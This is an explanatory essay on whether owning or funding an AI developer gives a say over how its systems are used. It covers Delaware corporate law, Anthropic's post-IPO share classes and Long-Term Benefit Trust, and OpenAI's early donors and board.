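# Does owning or funding an AI developer give a say over how its systems are used?

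## What does it mean to have a say over how an AI system is used?

An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI systems and decides what happens to them afterwards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are the best-known independent developers. Google and Meta are much larger companies with AI developers inside them. Building these systems costs far more than founders can pay, so the money comes from venture funds, technology companies, sovereign wealth funds, employees who take part of their pay in shares and, in OpenAI's early years, donors. These funders often do not get to decide how the systems are used, because company law separates putting money into a business from running it.

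Outsiders gain influence over a developer in four main ways: by holding shares in it, by negotiating governance rights such as a board seat or a veto over certain actions, by supplying or licensing something it needs, such as computing power, or by regulating it. How much influence each of these gives depends on the decision.

### The decisions, and who makes them

A deployment decision is a choice to release, restrict, withhold or withdraw an AI system, or to set who may use it and for what. The first such decision usually comes before the public has heard of a model, when the developer's own staff start to work with it, and research managers and executives presumably make it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most capable systems to be used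 internally first, and some perhaps to be used only internally, since a company that can automate its own research may gain more by keeping the tool than by selling it. In April 2025 they found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, but conceded that outsiders know very little about this stage.

The procedure for release, when people outside the developer get access, is more formal. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for severe risks, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the outcome. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development,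 whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said it was still the foundation of its approach.

Release is rarely all or nothing, because a developer can set access tiers, giving a few vetted customers the full version and everybody else a more restricted one. Executives typically settle these tiers with product and safety staff. The developer can also restrict uses through rules that customers accept when they sign up. At OpenAI, the platform safety teams write those rules, monitor how customers behave and act against violators, according to OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025). A developer can also cut off one customer, which is routine enforcement, or take a whole model out of service, which executives decide, along with the board if enough money is at stake.

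All these people decide as employees, officers or directors. Many also own shares, but the shares don't entitle them to decide.

### Four degrees of a say

There are four degrees of influence over a decision about how an AI system is used. Information means the developer has to tell somebody about the decision. Voice means the people deciding have to listen to somebody, but can then do as they like. A veto lets somebody stop the decision by refusing consent. Direction lets somebody make the decision or order others to make it.

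A veto is weaker than it looks because it can only preserve the status quo. Someone with the right to block releases cannot force a release or have a model withdrawn once it is out, because that takes the power to direct the developer. Information also loses most of its value if it comes late. Someone briefed on the day of a release, rather than a month before, can complain but no longer has time to argue against it.

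A company can give the same body different degrees of say over different matters. Version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing severe risks, took effect in April 2026. Under it, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake that elects a majority of the company's board, receives regular briefings (information), may request an external review of the company's risk reports, and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The last of these powers is a veto over who does the reviewing and does not extend to the release itself.

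### Money and control

Owning 10% of a company involves at least two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights are rights to a share of the company's profits or value. Control rights are rights to make, block or delegate its decisions, including by choosing its directors. In a simple company, owners hold both together, but the law lets founders separate them almost however they like.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets their default voting rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, each share carries one vote unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's charter) provides otherwise. A charter can give some shares ten votes and others none, give votes to lenders, and take nearly all votes away from shareholders. Shareholders can also transfer their votes to a trustee and still collect dividends. The Code's *Directors and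 Officers* also allows one class of shares to elect particular directors, who may have more than one vote each in the boardroom. An investor who holds a convertible note, a loan exchangeable for shares on agreed terms, may have billions at stake but no vote until the exchange.

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart gave the standard explanation of why control matters even when a contract sets out who may do what. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every situation, and spelling out even the foreseeable ones costs too much. A contract therefore assigns some specific rights, and somebody has to decide everything else. Grossman and Hart called the rights to make those remaining decisions "residual rights of control", and they defined ownership of an asset as holding them.

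Suppose a cloud company gives a developer computing power and receives a licence to sell the developer's model to businesses. The contract fixes prices, covers resale and rules out a few uses, but it doesn't say whether the developer may offer police forces a version with fewer safeguards, because nobody thought of it. When a police force asks for one, the developer decides, because it owns the model. The cloud company can object or bargain at the next renewal, but it has no right to stop the developer. Grossman and Hart also argued that a party without residual control invests less, because it fears that the owner will exploit whatever the contract left open. AI contracts leave a lot open, because models acquire abilities after the parties have signed and customers find uses that neither side had in mind.

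This theory is easy to misapply to shares, because the company, not its shareholders, owns the model. Residual control over the model therefore belongs to whoever acts for the company, and company law clearly defines who that is.

### Delaware's default: the directors manage

Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code places a company's business and affairs "under the direction of a board of directors", unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The board appoints the officers, who run the company from day to day. Shareholders elect the directors and can usually remove them. They also vote on a few fundamental matters: mergers, sales of substantially all the assets, dissolution, and changes to the charter. Launching a product, even a dangerous one, is not among them. Open Casebook, a free collection of law-school texts, rejects the comfortable idea that shareholders run the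 company.

Courts reinforce this division through the business judgment rule. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that judges defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. Even if a decision was a mistake, a shareholder who sues over it has to show that something was wrong with the directors or how they made it, such as a personal interest in the outcome or a failure to inform themselves.

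Investors can bargain for more. They have long asked companies to sign agreements that require the board to get an investor's consent before taking certain actions. When a pension fund challenged one such agreement, Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, ruled that the statute prevails over market practice. The legislature then amended the statute, and section 122(18) of the Delaware Code now allows a company to contract with current or prospective shareholders notwithstanding section 141(a). So an investor may, in principle, negotiate a veto over releases. But the company must agree to it, and the investor's bargaining position is strongest before it hands over the money.

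### Companies with a mission, nonprofits and gifts

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company with shareholders and a board, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter.

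The enforcement provisions make this duty less demanding than it sounds. A director satisfies it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the benefit, but it need not publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

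A judge first ruled on these duties in July 2026, in a dispute over the sale of a company. When an ordinary company sells control, Delaware judges apply the Revlon standard, which requires directors to seek the best price. In Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this standard does not apply to a PBC's directors because the statute requires them to weigh more than price, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). He applied the lenient statutory test instead. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) reports that he also suggested the directors' process would have survived a stricter test.

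This is one trial court's ruling, and it concerned a sale. Still, if a PBC's shareholders cannot insist on the highest price when the company is sold, they can hardly insist on a release date. The PBC form shifts discretion to the directors, and it protects a board that releases a risky model as much as one that holds back a lucrative model.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. In Delaware it is usually a nonstock corporation, which has members instead. Each member has one vote by default, but the charter can set other voting rules, and in many nonprofits the sitting directors choose their successors. Nobody holds cash-flow rights, so nobody can acquire control by buying them. The state attorney general oversees charities on the public's behalf. A nonprofit may own part of a public benefit corporation (PBC) and appoint its directors, as the OpenAI Foundation does with OpenAI Group PBC, but Delaware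 does not let a nonprofit merge with a PBC.

Donors to a charity get the fewest rights of any funders. They receive no shares, no vote and no claim on later profits. If they want the money to serve a particular purpose, they must specify it in the terms of the gift, and even then it is usually the attorney general, not the donor, who can take the charity to court. Donors who also sit on the board have a say as directors, but only until they leave the board.

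### A shareholder with 10% of the votes wants a delay

Suppose an AI developer is an ordinary Delaware company with one class of shares, one vote per share and no special agreements with investors. On 1 March it announces that it will release a new model on 1 April. A fund that holds 10% of the votes has read the announcement, thinks the safety testing looks rushed, and wants the company to wait until 1 July.

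The fund can start by asking. A holder of that size will probably get a meeting with the chief executive or the chair within days, though it has no right to one, and the board can turn the request down without giving a reason. Asking takes little effort and is the fund's best chance.

If the answer is no, the fund may want to know what the directors knew. Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets any shareholder inspect certain company records for a purpose reasonably related to its interest as a shareholder. The fund must send a sworn written demand that describes its purpose and the records it seeks. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the fund can apply to the Court of Chancery, which has no statutory deadline to rule. These records include board minutes, material that went to the board and any contract that gives another investor special rights. To obtain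 test results that never reached the board, the fund must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific documents are essential to its purpose. The company may also black out unrelated passages and insist on confidentiality. If the company cooperates, the fund has its papers by the second week of March, but having them does not change the release date.

Next it might try to put the matter to the other shareholders. The notice period for a meeting is 10 to 60 days, which would allow one in mid-March, but only the board can call a special meeting unless the charter or bylaws authorise somebody else. Some companies' bylaws give that power to holders of a set percentage of shares, but the statute does not. Even if the meeting took place, a resolution ordering the board to wait until July would conflict with section 141(a), which allows exceptions in the statute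 or the charter and does not mention shareholder resolutions. The shareholders could not solve this by changing the charter on their own, because in Delaware an amendment has to start with the board.

Shareholders can replace the directors, and they may not need a meeting to do it. Unless the charter forbids it, holders of enough votes can act by signing written consents, without prior notice. Removing directors takes a majority of all the votes, so the fund needs more than 40 further percentage points, which is over 44% of the shares it does not own. It has 60 days from the delivery of the first consent to collect enough of them, but for its purposes it must finish by 31 March. A few telephone calls might be enough if a handful of investors hold most of the company, but the fund has no realistic chance if ownership is spread among thousands.

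This is the only way shareholders could force a change before 1 April, and it could fail for several reasons. The charter may rule out written consents. The board may be staggered, with only a third of the seats up for election each year, in which case shareholders can normally remove a director only for cause. A disagreement about a launch date is unlikely to qualify. If the fund removes only some directors, the rest are by default allowed to fill the empty seats themselves, so to be safe the fund has to remove the whole board and elect a new one in the same document. The new directors would owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders rather than act as the fund's agents, and after seeing the test results they might still decide to release on 1 April.

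Under one provision, holders of 10% of the voting stock can ask the Court of Chancery to order an election if the directors in office make up less than half of the full board when they fill a vacancy. This could matter after many directors resign, but it doesn't help shareholders when a full board merely disagrees with them.

The annual meeting comes too late unless it falls in March. A shareholder can ask the court to order one only if the company has failed to hold it within 30 days after the appointed date or, if there is no date, within 13 months after the last meeting. Directors are elected by plurality, so a 10% holder cannot elect anyone on its own unless the charter provides for cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all its votes on one candidate. With N seats up for election and every share voting, a shareholder then needs just over 1/(N + 1) of the votes to guarantee one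 seat. For nine seats that is just over 10%, so the fund narrowly misses. For ten it is about 9.1%, so the fund gets a director, who can inspect the company's records and has one of the board's ten votes. On a staggered board of nine, only three seats are open at each election, so the threshold is just over 25%, and winning a majority takes two annual elections.

If the company is listed, the fund may also propose a resolution. At present the company must print it in its proxy materials, the papers on which shareholders vote, if the proposer meets conditions on ownership and timing and none of 13 grounds for exclusion applies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). To leave the proposal out, the company must give notice 80 calendar days before it files the final papers, according to Baker Botts' *SEC to Defer to Companies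 Excluding Most Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals*. That notice period is nearly as long as the delay the fund wants. Most such proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore one even if it wins a majority.

Shareholders may soon lose this route. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets, proposed abolishing the rule and leaving shareholder proposals to state law and company documents, in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Shareholders would then have to solicit votes at their own expense and comply with each company's advance-notice bylaws, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026). They could still use more confrontational methods. A&O Shearman's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action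 Relief Process* lists "vote no" campaigns against sitting directors, contested elections and litigation.

Litigation could in theory be fast enough, since the Court of Chancery can hear urgent cases within weeks, but the obstacle is the business judgment rule. The Delaware Code also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers or from experts chosen with reasonable care, so a board that read a favourable report from its own safety team is in a strong position. If the company were a public benefit corporation, the fund would easily meet the 2% threshold for a suit over the balance of interests, but it would then have to show that no sensible person would have approved a release on 1 April.

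Finally, the fund can sell its shares. Another investor buys them, so the sale takes no money from the company, though it may embarrass the board, and a falling share price may worry it. Refusing to join the next funding round is a more serious threat if the company needs one soon. But that threat depends on money the fund has not yet handed over, and a lender or chip supplier with no shares could make a similar one.

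The fund's 10% stake thus gives it a voice and some information, but the fund can block or direct decisions only if enough other shareholders join it. The other channels have different limits.

| Channel | Degree of say it can give in principle | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Information and voice for a minority; a majority can choose the directors and block fundamental changes | Votes per share, who elects the board, what the other holders want |
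| Negotiated governance rights | Any degree, up to a veto over releases or the power to appoint the board | What the developer agreed to, and whether the wording covers the case |
| Supply and licensing | Voice, and a veto over uses that the contract rules out; direction over the customer's or licensee's own use | How easily the developer can find another supplier or customer |
| Regulation | Any degree, including an order to withdraw a system | Legal authority, and the means and will to enforce it |

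## How much can Anthropic's investors decide?

Outside investors own most of Anthropic but cannot win a vote against its founders. In an ordinary Delaware company, a fund with 10% of the votes can at least try to persuade the other shareholders to replace the board, but at Anthropic that would fail. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO) of about 980 million shares at $83 each, which The Tech Portal describes as the largest on record. At that price the shares outstanding were worth about $1.1 trillion.

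### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Classes A and N give holders a claim on the company's profits and value, while the other three exist only to allocate votes. The terms described here come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus, filed on 26 October, and from reports on it and its later versions.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits and value | When it ends or changes |
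|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and earlier investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes | No expiry |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No | Ends some time after fewer than three founders remain |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No | No expiry date |
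| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes | Becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No | Ends with Class F |

The Class F share's votes adjust at each vote so that they always make up 50.1% of the total, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus. With roughly 7.45 billion Class A shares in existence, the Class F share currently counts for about 7.48 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, it would count for about 8.48 billion, and the founders would keep their majority. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company telling buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect the outcome of a stockholder vote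 or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote".

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, an early draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September gave those seats to Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and a director the company had yet to name. The Trust elects the other four directors, so the Class F share does not give the founders a majority on the board.

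Nor does it let them order the release of a model, because stockholders don't vote on releases. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Trust and Founder LLC formally elect the directors between them, the directors supervise management, and executives and staff decide how to build, deploy and price Claude. The founders have a large say over releases mostly because of their jobs. Besides the Amodeis, they include the chief science officer, the chief compute officer and the chief architect. The Class F share makes it very hard for outside investors to pressure them in those jobs.

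### How Amazon's and Google's loans became shares

Amazon owns about 14.7% of Anthropic and Google about 13.7%, according to the French technology site Clubic, which drew on filings from the days before the listing. Amazon has 1.92 billion shares and Google 1.79 billion, all of them Class N, so neither company has a vote on general matters. The law requires only narrow exceptions. In Delaware, for example, a class gets a separate vote on a charter amendment that would make its own rights worse.

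Amazon first invested in Anthropic by buying notes in 2023 and 2024 that could be converted into shares at a fixed price, about $2.09 a share for one year's notes and $5.05 for the other's. Leaving interest aside, a billion dollars of notes converts into about 478 million shares at $2.09, worth nearly $40 billion at the offer price of $83. At $5.05, it converts into about 198 million shares, worth $16 billion. The notes gave Amazon a very large financial stake in Anthropic's success, but it received non-voting shares when it converted them.

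Amazon has converted only some of its notes into Anthropic shares. Converting the rest would give it roughly 1.6 billion more shares and bring its stake to 23.8%. Clubic, citing Bloomberg, reports that a 12% cap limits these conversions and that Amazon has promised to keep to it. Amazon already holds more than 12% of the outstanding shares, so the cap presumably uses a broader count. Anthropic has about 18 billion shares if options, unconverted notes and similar instruments are included, and Amazon now holds less than 11% of that total.

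Google also got part of its stake from notes, but it bought some shares outright, spending about $10 billion in a $26 billion private placement that accompanied the IPO. Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC also took part. Several of these companies supply Anthropic with computing power or chips, and any leverage they have as suppliers is separate from their shares.

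Class N stock has no votes, but it converts to voting Class A stock when sold to an unaffiliated investor. If Amazon sold its whole stake to one such investor, the buyer would own about a fifth of the Class A shares. Those shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so the buyer would have about 10% of it, and the founders would still hold a majority. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company on Lichtenberg's figures, into its Public Benefit Fund. Those shares do not vote either, so management cannot use them to add to the founders' majority.

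### Counting the votes

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder holds between 237 million and 241 million Class A shares after selling some in the offering, for a total of about 1.67 billion. These figures include a small number of options and stock units. Amazon's and Google's percentages imply that Anthropic has about 13.07 billion shares outstanding. These numbers allow a rough comparison of ownership and votes, though the final percentages will differ slightly because the company enlarged the offering after publishing them.

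| Holder | Share of the company | Share of the general vote |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | 0% |
| Google | 13.7% | 0% |
| The seven founders | 12.8% | about 61% (50.1% through Class F, about 11% through their own Class A shares) |
| Other Class A holders | about 44% | about 39% |
| Other Class N holders | about 15% | 0% |

If every share had carried one vote, the founders together would have had fewer votes than Amazon alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* similarly argued in September that an even split among seven founders leaves each with a modest stake, and that without supervoting shares they would have had limited say once the public bought in.

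The other Class A holders have less power than their 39% of the vote suggests. The Banzhaf power index measures how often a voter can change a result, across every possible coalition of voters. A voter is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that voter. The voter's index is the number of times it is critical, divided by the sum of those counts for all voters.

If a simple majority decides, a coalition wins if and only if it includes the Class F share, which carries at least 50.1% of the votes by itself. It is therefore critical to every winning coalition, and no other holder is ever critical to one. The Class F share has an index of 1, and every other holder has an index of 0, however many shares they own.

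If a decision required two-thirds of the general vote, the Class F share could no longer win alone. With 50.1% of the vote, it would fall 16.6 percentage points short and would need about a third of the Class A votes, which make up the other 49.9%. Suppose three investors owned equal parts of Class A, each with about 16.63% of the general vote. The Class F share plus any one of them would just reach two-thirds, so there would be seven winning coalitions: the Class F share with one investor (three ways), with two (three ways) or with all three (one way). The Class F share would be critical to all seven, so nothing could pass without it. Each investor would be critical only to the coalition in which it was the Class F share's sole partner. The index would therefore be 7/10 for the Class F share and 1/10 for each investor.

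The founders own about 22.5% of Class A, so if they all voted the same way, they would need only about one in seven of the other Class A votes to reach two-thirds. Outside investors would have to unite about 86% of their own votes to block them, so even this hypothetical rule would rarely give outsiders a veto.

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to vote the Class F share, though some decisions need a larger majority, according to Libnanews. Four founders can therefore decide an ordinary stockholder vote. Any four together own about 955 million shares, or 7.3% of the company, worth about $79 billion at the offer price. That is about half the value of Amazon's stake, which is worth about $159 billion.

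The gap between the founders' ownership and their voting power will probably widen. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave any four of them with about 1.5% of the company together. A founder who sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC, but Lichtenberg reports that one could give away 98% of their shares and still keep it. Four founders at that limit would together own about 0.15% of Anthropic and still control the general vote.

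No founder has this power alone. Dario Amodei has one of seven votes, so four of his colleagues can outvote him. If the other six each tossed a coin to decide how to vote, his vote would decide the outcome only when they split three against three, which would happen in 20 of 64 cases, or about 31%.

The public has real power only if the founders, who have worked together for years, disagree and cannot form a majority. In that case, the Class F share generally follows the split among Class A votes, subject to a quorum. With seven founders and a yes-or-no question, this can happen only if a founder abstains, but once one founder has left, the remaining six could split evenly. Class A holders would then decide the result, including the founders, who may vote their Class A shares as they please. Evenly divided founders would roughly cancel each other out, leaving the decision to the other holders.

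### The Trust, and who can overrule it

Only the Long-Term Benefit Trust can give the founders a board they did not choose. Its trustees elect their own successors. In late 2023 the Trust elected one of five directors and was due to elect three later, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. It now has the right to elect four of seven.

An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it had filled all its board seats. This was accurate but omitted that a board can dismiss a chief executive, and that directors elected by the Trust will by then make up a majority of the board. NDTV Profit likewise reports that, under the present structure, the Trust has no direct power to fire Dario Amodei and works through its choice of directors. Popular AI adds that the prospectus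 denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees disliked a planned release, they could advise against it, or replace directors who supported it and hope that the new ones objected, though the new directors would still have to use their own judgement.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. Hadfield was right about the formal powers, at least for the time when the Trust would elect a majority of the board. But Israel had a reason for confidence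 that OpenAI's investors lacked, because Anthropic's stockholders could get rid of the Trust.

In May 2026, before the IPO, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter wrote in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could terminate the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed. They called this power a "kill switch" and expected the threat alone to discourage trustees from sacrificing too much profit. It was the strongest power investors had over Anthropic, though an indirect way to influence a release.

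The exact terms on which a supermajority of stockholders could override the Trust were never public. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter as it stood in early October, found no provision in the charter for such an override. The charter allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock, but only if the Trust itself agreed. The mechanism therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, so outsiders could not know how large the supermajority was or whether Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares counted towards it. Those two companies together own over a quarter of Anthropic, so counting their shares could have made a large difference. Anthropic had disclosed, in a clause quoted in *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, that long-standing stockholders with a large enough stake could enforce the trust agreement,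 but a right to enforce the agreement does not include a right to abolish the Trust.

The listing appears to have moved the power to overrule the Trust from investors to insiders. The blogger thezvi, who went through the S-1 in detail, concludes that the founders and employees can now overrule the Trust together. The founders would use the Class F share, and the employees would use Class E shares, which vote only on special matters. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This is one commentator's reading, and a lawyer's would be useful. But it fits the prospectus cover, where Anthropic gives Class E votes on "certain limited matters", and neither thezvi nor Popular AI describes a similar power for Class A holders.

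If thezvi is right, the change creates a problem for the Trust's independence. The Trust chooses most of the board, which supervises the founders as executives, but it can keep its powers only as long as the founders or the employees want it to. However, the founders cannot overrule the Trust by themselves, and the employees with the most votes are those who have promised to give the most away. These employees have less personal wealth at stake in a quick release than an ordinary shareholder with the same number of shares. They may still be loyal to the executives they work for, and their chosen charities also benefit from a higher share price.

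The Trust has also been slow to use the powers it has. In 2024 it had two departed trustees to replace and an empty board seat to fill, according to the post on the certificate of incorporation. Jay Kreps, a director, resigned in May 2026, and by 7 October the Trust had still not filled his seat. The Trust was entitled to elect a majority of the board, but the vacancy left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties on the board, so the Trust's directors could not outvote the others if he opposed them.

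Four of the Trust's own five seats were filled at the time of the S-1. The trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. thezvi considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support that judgement, although a trustee can ask a board hard questions without being a machine-learning researcher.

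### When founders leave

Founders lose their place in Founder LLC if they resign from Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. Control does not pass to the public as soon as a founder leaves. When only three founders remain, two of them form a majority, and at their present holdings those two would own about 3.7% of the company.

The Class F share starts to expire once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Libnanews reports that Anthropic then takes the share back, without paying for it, after a 450-day transition. Class F would therefore end about a year and a half after the fifth founder leaves. The draft prospectus also counted founders' successors, which could postpone the date further.

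Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. This would give public investors real votes for the first time, but the Trust would keep its right to elect a majority of the board. Reuters reported, in an article carried by KSL, that the board would also split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. Investors would therefore need several annual elections to replace even the directors they choose. Because Class E ends together with Class F, employees would lose their part in any decision to overrule the Trust. thezvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point.

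Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. But because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors have wide discretion over how to balance that purpose against profit.

### What an unhappy investor can still do

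A fund that bought 10% of Anthropic's Class A stock would spend about $62 billion and get 5% of the general vote. If it wanted to delay a release, it could ask for a meeting, which Anthropic would no doubt grant to a holder of that size. It could also demand board records under Delaware law. But it could not replace any directors without the founders' support, and it could never replace the four whom the Trust elects. The founders could defeat any resolution it proposed, even if every other outside shareholder voted in favor. Doing so might embarrass them, since anyone could see how the outside shareholders had voted.

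Anthropic's listing has made it much easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance interests. While the company was private, suing would have required 2% of the shares, or about 260 million, worth over $21 billion at the offer price. Now that it is listed, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,100 shares. Thousands of investors can presumably afford that, but the lenient statutory test would still favour the directors.

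Investors can also refuse to provide more money. This threat is weaker than when Anthropic depended on a few large backers. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, before the IPO. But it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and will need either very fast growth or more capital to pay for them. Executives who expect to raise money again have a reason to care about the share price, even if nobody can vote them out.

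Before the IPO, earlier investors had a little more say. Holders of voting preferred shares elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required certain decisions to be approved by either that director or 61% of the board. A confidential agreement listed these decisions. Five of seven votes meet the 61% threshold, so she could not block a decision that five other directors supported. An amendment in September 2026 removed this rule, though the unpublished agreement on investors' rights may have left her with other powers.

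### Pauses and restricted releases

Decisions that cost investors money are the best test of their influence, and Anthropic has made several. It gave only limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. It has also chosen not to build image and video generators, which it considers commercially attractive, so that it can use its computing power for research and safety. In its prospectus, Anthropic presents both choices as examples of restraint and warns buyers that it may make decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Investors who bought shares after reading this warning will find it hard to complain about such decisions.

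These examples show that management is free to forgo revenue, but not that it will do so when the amount is large. Releasing a dangerous model narrowly can also be good business if a wide release would lead to lawsuits or regulation. thezvi reads the filing as a commitment to admit outside evaluators, but not to slow down unless the whole industry does. On that reading, competitors limit Anthropic's restraint more than its shareholders do.

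Pauses are a harder test because they delay the models that future revenue depends on. The newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outpace its safeguards. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion then, and it has since rewritten the policy. In the summer of 2026, while still private but preparing to go public, it paused some of its training and evaluation work.

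Stockholders have no vote on such a pause. Investors' only possible formal route was the confidential list of decisions that needed either their director's approval or a 61% majority of the board. It is not public whether the list covered pauses, but even if it did, the other directors could have outvoted her, so investors almost certainly had no veto. Knowing their formal powers isn't enough to tell who at Anthropic ordered the pauses, whether anyone called Amazon or Google first, or whether an investor objected in private. The pauses are equally consistent with investors having no influence or having been asked and agreed, perhaps because a serious accident a few months before the IPO would have cost them far more than a delay.

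## Who decided at OpenAI when its funders, board and staff disagreed?

OpenAI's disputes are better documented than any at Anthropic, whose investors did not publicly object to its pauses. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023 and reversed the decision within five days. In 2026, one of OpenAI's first donors took it to trial, and its directors testified. Funders took part in both disputes, but they had no vote on the dismissal, and the donor lost the trial.

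### What the donors got

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Musk gave it $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A nonprofit has no shares to give funders, so any formal say he had came from his board seat. By early 2018 he wanted control. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that he proposed either taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or folding OpenAI into Tesla. His co-founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever turned him down, and he left the board that year. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would remove a potential conflict of interest, since Tesla was doing more AI work.

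Musk could still put pressure on OpenAI, mainly by ending his donations. OpenAI was about to spend much more on staff and computing power, and it announced in the same notice that it was looking for more funders, so losing a rich donor presumably hurt. But he could not take back what he had already given, and his co-founders could look for money elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned about risks from advanced AI, negotiated better terms for slightly less money. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). As part of the deal, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this deal in response. It expected most of the benefit to come from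 the partnership rather than from how OpenAI used the money.

Open Philanthropy was paying for the chance to influence OpenAI. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. His board seat also gave him a vote. After Musk left, it was one of four on a board that could direct everything OpenAI did. No shareholder in Anthropic can buy anything comparable today.

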